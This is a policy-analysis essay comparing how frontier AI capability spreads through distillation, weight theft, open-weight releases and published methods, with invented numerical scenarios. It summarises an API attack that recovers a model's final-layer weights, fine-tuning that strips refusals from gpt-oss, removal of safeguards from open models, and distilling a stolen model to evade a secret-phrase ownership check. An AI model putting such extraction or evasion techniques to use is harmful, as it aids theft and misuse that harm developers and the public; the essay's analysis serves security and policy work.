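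The distillation campaigns are some indirect evidence that the companies behind them had not stolen Claude's weights, since a company that already had the weights would have less reason to run thousands of fraudulent accounts. It might still buy answers to save its own chips, however. The campaigns provide little evidence about what Chinese intelligence has, because a spy agency could have the weights without giving them to commercial laboratories.

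Khanna wrote in his letters that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. A state would probably keep a stolen model to itself, since sharing it would help its rivals. A criminal or extremist group might sell it or put it online, after which nobody could recall it. But such a group would first have to get past the laboratory's security, and RAND's levels imply that a company could stop most of these groups at SL3, well before it could stop a leading state.

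### Recovering part of a model through its API

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that falls between theft and distillation. It recovered some of the actual weights of commercial models using only their APIs.

They exploited the way a language model produces its scores. Just before choosing a token, the model has summarized the text so far in a list of numbers, h. Its final layer multiplies h by a table of weights, W, to produce a logit for each token in the vocabulary:

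z = Wh

The list h is much shorter than the list of logits. If h has 1,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the 50,000 logits can vary in only 1,000 independent ways. An attacker can collect complete lists of logits for different prompts until each new list is just a combination of the earlier ones. The number of independent lists is the length of h. From the same data, the attacker can calculate W, up to an unknown change of coordinates:

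recovered table = W × G

where G is a square table of numbers that the attacker can't determine from the logits.

The APIs returned the probabilities of only a few likely tokens, but they let customers raise the score of any token they chose. Carlini and colleagues used this setting to bring one token after another into the returned group, then worked out the original logits from the results. They recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

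The final layer contains only a small share of a large model's weights. In a model with a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 10,000 numbers in h, it would contain a billion weights, or one in a thousand. The method doesn't recover the earlier layers, because the calculations between them and the output are not simple multiplications. A thief could not run the final layer by itself, and it would be useful mainly for learning something about the model's architecture.

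RAND lists this kind of extraction separately from distillation, which doesn't recover any of the teacher's own weights. But restricting access to token probabilities helps prevent both.

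## Publishing research and releasing weights

Publication is voluntary, whereas theft and distillation take something that a developer wants to keep. Laboratories publish training methods and sometimes the weights of whole models, and scientists publish research that others could misuse.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 but explained little about how OpenAI had achieved the model's results. o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and beat people with PhDs on a set of science problems. OpenAI credited a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, but didn't publish the algorithm.

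OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning from users, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train on the reasoning. Competitors still learned from the o1 announcement that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked, and roughly how well.

Four months later, DeepSeek published a method of its own. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. A program checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had marked off its reasoning in the required way, and the two checks counted equally. DeepSeek also explained why it avoided neural graders for reasoning problems, so readers did not have to discover the graders'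 weaknesses themselves.

DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data or code. Within days, Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, started a public project to rebuild the missing parts. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that a similar method, using about $30 of computing, taught a model with 3 billion weights to check and revise its work on a number puzzle. These early efforts confirmed parts of the method but didn't produce another R1, which also depended on DeepSeek's expensive base model.

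*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model and notes that Meta's open-weight Llama-3-405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. Withholding the method behind o1 therefore seems to have given OpenAI only a short lead, though DeepSeek may have started its own work before OpenAI announced o1. Once DeepSeek published the method, a university group could experiment with it without discovering it first.

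### How GPT-3's methods spread

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, examines GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, and eight similar models that other developers built over the next two years. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI's description, but the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months.

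| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including trial and error | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Computing was the main obstacle to replication, followed by expertise. Cottier estimates that computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries in a typical project of this kind. Replication became cheaper partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient. Published research and free software also made the work easier.

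The most valuable thing OpenAI published was evidence that such a large model would be so useful. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build one. Cottier thinks that without the papers on GPT-3 and on how models improve with scale, another developer would have made the discovery about six months later, with a plausible range of one to 18 months. Publication sped up the spread of an idea that would probably have spread anyway through independent discovery.

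The finer details mattered less. Rethink Priorities estimates that publishing all of a model's training settings saves someone replicating it about 8% of the computing cost. A lack of free training code delayed EleutherAI, an independent research collective, by around two months, but Meta by only two weeks. A large laboratory can work out most of these details itself, so publishing them helps smaller developers more.

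Cottier acknowledges that many of these estimates could be wrong by a large factor, and they all come from one family of models. Still, o1 and R1 broadly fit the pattern. The announcement of o1 showed what was possible, and DeepSeek already had the chips and expertise to pursue it.

Using a finished model was far cheaper than making one. Cottier estimated that running BLOOM, an open-weight model about the size of GPT-3, for a day would cost $240 and produce 150 million words. He thought hundreds to thousands of people had the skill and money to run such a model independently, while the only developers known to have built one were well-funded companies, sometimes with academic or state partners.

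### Dangerous science in journals

In 2011, two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

That December, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to pause such work. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting then favored full publication, and in March the board reversed its position after reviewing revised manuscripts. Its members voted unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared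 in full by the end of June.

Supporters of publication argued that health officials could watch for similar changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines sooner. Critics replied that this benefit was uncertain and that anyone with the right skills could use the papers to make a dangerous virus.

In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, published a warning about software that designs medicines. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, they had tested what their own program would produce if someone used it to cause harm. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The scientists made none of the molecules and withheld important details from the publication.

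Turning a list of predicted molecules into a weapon would still require someone to make the substance, and some of the predictions may be wrong. The warning showed chemists and regulators a danger that many had overlooked, but it also revealed to potential attackers that the approach might work. Cottier found that this kind of information was valuable in the case of GPT-3.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

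*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to judge such cases. Publication helps attackers less if they would have found the information anyway or can't use it. It gives the most help to those in what the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

Publication helps defenders only if it tells them something new that they can act on. Someone has to develop a fix, and it has to reach everyone at risk. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because programmers can write a patch within weeks and automatic updates deliver it to users.

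Publication helps defenders less in other fields than in software. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that a centrifuge blueprint helps a country enrich uranium but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. By the same reasoning, the H5N1 papers would have been most useful to defenders if they improved surveillance or vaccines, both of which work more slowly than a software update.

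Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask which rule they would want the whole field to follow. Scientists sometimes argue that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a reason for an individual decision, since everyone could use the same excuse.

#### Applying the argument to AI

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after OpenAI had delayed releasing the full weights of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. Critics compared the model to a software flaw that researchers should disclose so that others could fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. For example, criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people can't easily stop recognizing each other by voice.

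Shevlane and Dafoe also doubted that detection would solve the problem. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that once a detector had removed the articles it recognized, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They left out other benefits of publication, such as economic growth, so their conclusion was not a complete case for secrecy.

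The case for openness should be strongest in cybersecurity, because defenders can repair software, but even a repair can help attackers. According to a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't received them yet. AI can shorten the time an attacker needs to understand a fix, so defenders have to deliver fixes faster.

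In biology, defenders are at a greater disadvantage if a new pathogen has no vaccine or treatment. A capable model might also enable more people to use a paper by explaining it to them. They would still need materials and laboratory skill, but a result published in 2012 may be useful to more people now than it was then.

A paper on reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because it contains neither an attack nor a defense. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that a strong scientific insight has the greatest effect on highly capable groups that couldn't quite reach it themselves. Code is more useful to less capable groups, and weights to those that can't pay for training. A method such as DeepSeek's would therefore help rival laboratories most, while for a small group R1's weights were more useful than the method.

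### Why nobody can recall released weights

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't withdraw them once they are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one of the defining features of open-weight risk. The framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and Zhipu AI, which releases some of the most capable open-weight models.

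After a developer releases a model's weights, users can store copies on private machines and redistribute them. Deleting the original download doesn't affect those copies, and users don't have to switch if the developer publishes a safer version. If one skilled person removes the safeguards and posts the altered model, many people without that skill can use it.

Licenses offer little protection. Meta's license for its open-weight models banned military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used the models for military purposes (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). A developer may have no practical way to enforce its terms abroad.

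Testing before release is therefore especially important for open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can respond if users discover a dangerous ability after launch, but the developer of an open model has to anticipate what users might add or remove over many years, including with methods that don't exist yet.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

OpenAI tried to anticipate such changes before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as they could make it. They imagined an attacker who had good engineers, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a similar model from scratch.

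They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's score on general science questions held steady. They then used further reinforcement learning to improve its performance in biology, where it trained with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, where it trained on hacking exercises.

The released model scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above human experts on those questions. It remained well below experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task.

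The retrained model did one point better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, but worse on OpenAI's other biology tests and in cybersecurity. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. In separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the retrained model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

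OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but wouldn't substantially advance them. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the competing open models the same dangerous training, so the real difference may have been smaller than measured. But an attacker can use training methods that appear long after OpenAI finished its tests. The benchmarks also don't measure whether a person could complete a dangerous project with the model's help.

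Comparing a new model only with existing open ones can also hide a gradual increase in danger. If every developer releases a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each release looks acceptable, but the total increase can be large. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about what rule a whole field should follow applies here too.

OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some biological data in the model's pre-training, but its biology scores were not noticeably different from those of a similar closed model. *Deep Ignorance* reported a much stronger effect in smaller models from more thorough filtering. A large model may still be able to learn the material from the half that is left in.

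### How far open-weight models lag

Estimates of the lag compare an open-weight model with the first closed model that performed about as well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made this comparison for hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), and Epoch AI has made several estimates for general and cyber ability.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag |
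|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, tests of models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The figures for general ability come from an index that combines many benchmarks. In April 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4. But Epoch AI gives a plausible range of about 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so a difference of one or two months in the estimated lag may not be meaningful.

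AISI's evaluation included 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. No one defended the simulated networks, and AISI didn't fully optimize the open models.

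*How far behind are open models* argues that familiar public benchmarks underestimate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. If so, a four-month lag on public tests might be closer to eight months. However, some private testers use outside companies to run the open models, and poor service from those companies could make the gap look larger than it is.

An average lag also hides sudden jumps. In April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest gains in cyber ability it had seen, in the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will soon make similar gains. Until they do, defenders with early access to the closed models can find and repair weaknesses, but they don't know how long they have.

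A small group may have to wait longer for a model that it can run cheaply. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less earlier. Someone who can rent a server doesn't have to wait for a model that small.

### Distill first, then release

A group that can't distill a frontier model itself can benefit when a laboratory does so and publishes the weights. The laboratory buys or otherwise obtains a closed model's answers, trains its own large model on them and then trains it further with reinforcement learning. The group gets the resulting model without needing thousands of accounts, a large base model or a cluster of chips for training.

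Running an open-weight model costs no more than running a stolen one of the same size. R1, for example, would fit on a single eight-chip server if stored at 4 bits per weight. AISI estimated that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developer's advertised price. With V4-Pro it would cost $1.19.

Others can then distill the open model, without API limits, into one that runs on cheaper machines. The developer of the original closed model cannot control this second transfer either.

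GLM-5.3 is the closest known example involving a dangerous capability. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu collected another American company's solutions to hacking exercises before releasing the model. Epoch AI later ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on its cyber index, and GLM-5.3 was the model that turned Firefox fixes into attacks.

This sequence makes the two-step route plausible, but it doesn't show how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from the purchased answers. Zhipu also had its own base model, data and reinforcement learning. CAISI judged that Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, was probably better at cyber tasks than every other open-weight model then available, though it was still well behind the best closed American models.

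The measured lags show how long open-weight models take to catch up using all methods combined, so distillation could account for much or little of that speed. Some open models don't depend on it. OpenAI, for example, made gpt-oss itself and released the weights, so the public got them without anyone distilling an American model without permission.

The two-step route weakens the argument that adversarial distillation matters only to companies with many chips. Perhaps only these companies can do the first step at scale, but they can pass the result on to everyone else. Tse and colleagues point out that running and modifying the largest open models still takes substantial computing power and expertise. This excludes many novices until somebody offers a modified version through a website, where using it takes no more skill than using any other chatbot.

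### Changing practices in 2025 and 2026

Cottier was 70% confident in 2022 that the leading developers would publish less about their language models. *Publication decisions for large language models*, another part of his study, found that researchers still had strong incentives to share details of training. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training method, and its announcement of o1 gave similarly little detail.

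By contrast, DeepSeek published a paper on R1, and the peer-reviewed version, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, included details of the training costs. Outsiders can estimate the computing power used to train such models fairly well. Epoch AI rates its estimate for the May 2025 version of R1 as confident and its estimate for the closed model GPT-5 as speculative.

Some companies release the weights of some models and withhold those of others. OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, but kept its strongest models closed. Alibaba published the weights of a large Qwen3 model in July 2025, then offered Qwen3-Max in September and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 2026 only through an API. Meta, known for its open Llama models, launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing the weights. Moonshot and Zhipu continued to release their models' weights.

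Some developers have restricted even paid access. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from the public because of its cyber capabilities. If only selected customers can use the most dangerous models, ordinary distillers will find it harder to collect the models' answers, and an open-weight copy may take longer to appear.

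Developers' safety disclosures vary just as much. OpenAI published its worst-case tests, but Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released its leading open models of 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. They found no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to release, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Zhipu's joint framework with Concordia proposes stricter limits for open models because developers can't rely on controls after release, but companies don't have to follow it.

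The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing cyber risk covers some closed frontier models but apparently not open ones.

### What openness gives to research and defense

Researchers need weights to study how a model works internally or to see whether retraining can restore an ability that its developer tried to remove. Many of the experiments on distillation and safeguards depended on models that anyone can download. Lee and colleagues used Google's Gemma, and Tang and Yen trained student models from IBM's Granite and Alibaba's Qwen. With only an API, they couldn't have controlled the training or compared students that started from the same weights.

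Open weights also let outsiders check developers' claims about safety and repeat each other's work on a model that won't change or disappear. But outsiders still can't fully check how developers trained most of these models, because the releases leave out the data and training code.

Defenders can run an open model on their own computers and adapt it to their systems. A hospital, for example, could search its software for flaws without sending confidential material to an AI company. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Cisco has released open-weight models for finding vulnerabilities in code.

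Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can protect against millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated and says developers shouldn't release dangerous capabilities. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to guard against all of them. Defenders also need tools reliable enough for important systems, but attackers can tolerate many failures. He cites early polling in which experts leaned toward expecting AI to favor attackers in the short term. The case for openness is stronger for a model that helps find flaws before products ship than for one whose main new skill is exploiting flaws users haven't fixed.

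Some of these benefits don't require a public release. A developer can give security teams early access to a closed model through an API, or share weights with selected researchers. But LLaMA's weights leaked after Meta shared them with selected researchers.

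## The three routes compared

Publication has two columns in this comparison because a released model and a published method give their recipients very different things.

| | Distillation | Theft of weights | Released weights | Published methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much capability does the recipient get? | Part of the teacher's, mainly in the skills the distiller asked about | All of it | All of the released model's, which usually trails the best closed models by some months | None until someone trains a model |
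| What must the recipient already have? | A base model, good prompts, access to the teacher and some chips for training | A way past the developer's security, then a few servers | A server or two, or a website that runs the model | Engineers, data and enough chips for a training run |
| How fast is it? | Days for a small job, months for a large campaign | Minutes to days for the copying, often after months of preparation | As fast as the download | Months to years |
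| Do safeguards come too? | Filters and monitoring stay behind, and refusals may weaken | Filters and monitoring stay behind; refusals come with the weights, but the holder can remove them | Same as for theft | Only if the reader builds some |
| Can anyone notice it or undo it? | The provider can notice heavy traffic and close accounts, but can't withdraw the student | The victim may not notice for years and can't recall the copy | Everyone can see it, and nobody can recall it | Everyone can see it, and nobody can recall it |

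Someone who steals a training method is in nearly the same position as someone who reads a published one, except that fewer rivals know the stolen method.

### One capability on an invented scale

Suppose the dangerous capability is breaking into a defended company network, and a single scale measures how good any model is at it. A model that scores at least 60, the danger level T, gives a small criminal group serious help. The best closed model scores 90, and the distiller's base model scores 30.

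The student's score is

student = base + gap recovered × (teacher − base)

so the student reaches the danger level when

gap recovered ≥ (T − base) / (teacher − base)

With these numbers, the distiller has to recover (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 50%, of the gap. A distiller who recovers 40% gets a student that scores 30 + 0.4 × 60 = 54, just below the danger level.

Later, the provider releases a model that scores 120. The distiller uses the same base model and again recovers 40% of the gap, so the student scores 30 + 0.4 × 90 = 66. The better teacher has lowered the share of the gap needed to reach the danger level to 33%, so the distiller crosses that level without becoming more skilled.

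This calculation makes the strong assumptions that a single number can describe the capability and that the same danger level applies to every attacker. A real model might be good at finding software flaws but bad at moving through a network afterwards, and an attacker would need both skills. The danger level would also differ between an experienced hacker and a beginner.

The other assumption is that the distiller recovers the same share of a wider gap. If recovery falls as the teacher improves, the result can change completely:

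| Teacher's score | Gap recovered | Student's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40% | 54 | Below the danger level |
| 120 | 40% | 66 | Above it |
| 120 | 30% | 57 | Below it, but better than with the old teacher |
| 120 | 25% | 52.5 | Below it, and worse than with the old teacher |

The break-even point is about 27%. Below that, the distiller would do better to keep using the old teacher.

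#### Does recovery fall as the gap widens?

There is good evidence that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students from teachers of many different strengths, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. As the teacher improved, the student improved at first, then got worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the gap depends on how much the student can learn compared with the teacher, and that a difference in size is only one possible cause.

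They used distillation for pre-training and gave the students the teacher's full probabilities, so their results may not apply to someone who fine-tunes a finished model on bought answers. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) studies worked reasoning and is closer to that situation. It first repeats an earlier mathematics experiment and adds how well the students did before distillation, which the earlier experiment had left out. In most cases, distillation had made the students worse, so the gap recovered was negative. These students were recent models that already reasoned well.

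Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students. With one pair of teachers, a small model and a large one, distillation reliably helped on 11 of the tasks. On eight of those, the smallest students learned more from the weaker teacher, as expected from the capacity gap. But when one teacher was much better at a task than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's, mainly because it solved more problems and so supplied more correct examples. Most of the results come from single training runs with small test sets.

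Together, these studies make the third row of the table seem at least as plausible as the second. A distiller can usually expect some benefit from a much stronger teacher, but will probably close a smaller share of the gap when the gap is wider. This problem should be worse for small students than for students nearly as large as the teacher. Epoch AI's analyst would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

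#### The same capability by theft and publication

Someone who steals the first closed model has a score of 90 as soon as the model is running, regardless of their own base model or skill at distillation. The score stays at 90 when the provider's next model reaches 120, but 90 is already well above the danger level.

How much the theft adds depends on what else is available. If the stolen model scores 90 and the best open-weight model scores 30, the thief gains 60 points over everyone else, but if the open-weight model scores 85, the thief gains only five. Banerjee makes this argument about price in a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?* He doubts that a stolen frontier model would be worth much if open models were only a couple of months behind. He thinks theft is most worthwhile when the model isn't public yet, especially if the developer is using it to speed up its own AI research.

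If a developer publishes the weights of a model that scores 60, anyone with suitable hardware reaches the danger level that day. If open-weight models stay only several months behind closed ones, one will reach 60 fairly soon after the first closed model does, even if nobody distills without permission. Distillation would then bring that date forward, which could still matter a great deal to defenders who need the time to fix software.

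With a published method, the score depends on the reader's computing power and patience. If the computation needed keeps halving every eight months, as in the estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, and the reader's computing power doesn't grow, the wait is

months = 8 × log₂(computing power needed / computing power available)

A laboratory with half the computing power needed to reach 60 waits eight months, one with an eighth waits two years, and a small group with a thousandth waits more than six and a half years. The estimate may not apply to a particular dangerous skill, and six years is a long time to extend any trend in AI. But it shows why a method that greatly improves a large laboratory's next model may be almost useless to a small group.

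Even a laboratory with enough chips needs time to work out what works and run the training. Epoch AI treats three months as typical for the training alone. It also describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. AlphaFold 2 was tiny compared with a frontier language model, so seven months is probably near the fastest that someone working from published information could manage.

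### How the routes combine

Most distillers also rely on open publication. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite* describes a November 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate the answers. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba had already put online.

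The base model deserves more attention than it gets in the debate. At 40% recovery, the formula for the student's score becomes

student = 0.6 × base + 0.4 × teacher

so an extra point on the base model adds more to the student than an extra point on the teacher. With a teacher at 90, the distiller reaches the danger level by finding a base model that scores 40 instead of 30. To get there from the old base model, the teacher would have to improve by 15 points. The same is true whenever recovery is below half, provided that it stays constant. Each better open-weight release therefore helps distillers in addition to whatever it lets people do directly.

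If the developer of the open model had filtered the relevant knowledge out of its training data, so that the base model scored only 15 on this capability, the distiller would have to recover 60% of the gap instead of 50%. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers don't yet understand which capabilities this filtering works for. Filtering may work better against knowledge of pathogens than against dangerous computer skills, which are hard to separate from ordinary programming.

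Published methods increase the share that a distiller recovers. If a published way of choosing examples, or a round of reinforcement learning after distillation, raised recovery from 40% to 50%, the original student would score 60. The provider would see nothing unusual, because the distiller could use the same answers as before.

Distillation can also build on earlier distillation. CNAS describes training as a cycle in which each round of gains makes the next more productive. If the first distiller releases the student that scores 54, anyone who uses it as a base model needs to recover only 6 of the remaining 36 points, or 17%, to reach the danger level. The second step is harder than that figure suggests, because the first student has presumably already learned whatever was easiest. The second distiller would need new questions about what the first student still gets wrong.

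SCSP diagrams the whole sequence, from a reseller of American model access to a student model, then through open weights to other users, including states. It presents this as a general mechanism, not as the traced history of every model.

Someone who steals a model's weights can distill it without any of the provider's limits, and might do so to get a smaller version that runs on cheaper machines or to hide the theft. Banerjee points out that a developer could train its model to respond in a special way to a secret phrase, then test whether a suspicious model is a stolen copy by typing in the phrase. A student distilled from the stolen model would probably not respond in that way if it had never seen the phrase in training, so a state could use the student in public products with less risk of exposure.

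### If one route closes

A defense is less useful if it sends people to a different route. Anthropic says this has already happened within distillation, when Zhipu AI gave up on a well-protected Claude model and collected answers from another company's model instead. Restrictions on hardware seem to have had a similar effect. CNAS writes that China has responded to American chip controls by simultaneously getting chips or computing power elsewhere, conducting industrial espionage and using distillation.

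If China is already pursuing espionage alongside distillation, blocking distillation may not produce much more espionage. The two also require different people. A laboratory engineer who loses access to Claude can't start breaking into data centers, and is more likely to turn to an open-weight teacher model, paid experts or the laboratory's own model. The laboratory could ask its government for help, but a capable intelligence service probably already counts Claude's weights among its targets. Nobody appears to have directly studied whether blocking distillation leads to more espionage.

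Some defenses against distillation could make theft more attractive, however. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories could keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers, which would make it hard for others to keep up by distilling. In the example, distillers would never use the teacher that scores 120, and their student would stay at 54. But by Banerjee's argument, an unreleased model is the most valuable one to steal, so a developer that withholds a model needs to protect its weights better than before.

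Better protection of model weights might encourage countries to race harder. The Effective Altruism Forum post *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that a lead in AI is worth less if a rival can soon steal it, so securing the weights makes winning more valuable. The post doesn't claim that this effect is likely, or that better security would do more harm than good. Companies already compete intensely while their weights are vulnerable, so any extra incentive may be small.

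Closing one route can also weaken another. Fewer open releases would leave distillers with worse base models, so they would gain less from each answer they buy. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several controls that would have this kind of effect, including models that nobody can fine-tune to unlock new dangerous abilities. If researchers learned how to build such a model, its users would have trouble removing its refusals, and distillers would have trouble turning it into a dangerous student.

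The same list includes models that run only on particular hardware. A thief without that hardware would have little use for such a model, but the restriction would not prevent distillation, because a student model has its own weights and runs on whatever hardware its developer chooses. The list also includes giving only a limited set of users access to potentially dangerous systems, which would make distillation harder but wouldn't stop someone from stealing the weights.

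### Which route matters most to whom

For a **rival laboratory**, distillation is the most useful route in practice. The laboratory can start today, concentrate on its own weak areas and repeat the process with each new American model. Distillation also gives it the use of American chips, which matters if 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* is right that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that distillation lets Chinese companies develop models significantly faster and for less money.

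Published or stolen methods may be worth more to such a laboratory in the long run, since it can use them in every later model. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation doesn't produce a better model than ordinary training when both have enough data or computing power. If this also holds for much larger models, distillation mainly saves data and computing power, and it will become less useful to a laboratory that acquires more chips. Epoch AI doubts that copied methods give much of an advantage either, partly because the leading laboratories can copy in return.

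For a state's military or intelligence service, theft matters most, even if the service works closely with such a laboratory. The service may want one very capable model that it can use in secret, and it has a better chance than anyone else of getting past a developer's security. Distillation through an API requires it to send its questions to an American company, and published methods leave it with years of work.

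Released weights matter most to small, skilled groups. Such a group can't train a frontier model and has much less chance than a state of stealing one, but it can download an open model, remove its refusals and use it without anyone watching. In biology, the group may lose little capability by using an open model, since a retrained version of gpt-oss came close to OpenAI's closed o3 on some tests in 2025.

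Distillation comes second for the small group, as a way to improve the downloaded model at a particular task. That improvement could be decisive if the open model is just below the danger level. In the example, a group with a base model at 54 needs much less from the teacher than one with a base model at 30. Stolen weights would matter more than either route if somebody leaked them, but the group has to wait for that to happen.

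A lone novice mainly needs someone else to have put a capable model online without safeguards. All three routes can contribute to such a model, so a novice may benefit from a distillation campaign without knowing it happened.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that open-weight models could soon cross critical danger thresholds, since developers of closed models report that theirs are approaching them. Small groups and novices have the most to gain, because they have the fewest other ways to get such a model.

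### Which route should defenders put first?

CNAS argues that the United States should act on distillation without waiting for complete information. Chinese companies are already doing it at scale, it bypasses the protection of weights, and developers keep what they gain from each generation of American models. By contrast, there is no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model. Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, and both sides have an interest in the answer. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to The Straits Times. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design were equally important.

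The overall trend in the American lead over China doesn't show how much distillation has narrowed it. SCSP estimates from an Epoch AI chart that the lead on a broad index of ability fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November. The American agencies say Chinese companies were distilling throughout 2025, so distillation at that scale evidently didn't stop the gap from widening, though the gap might have widened further without it.

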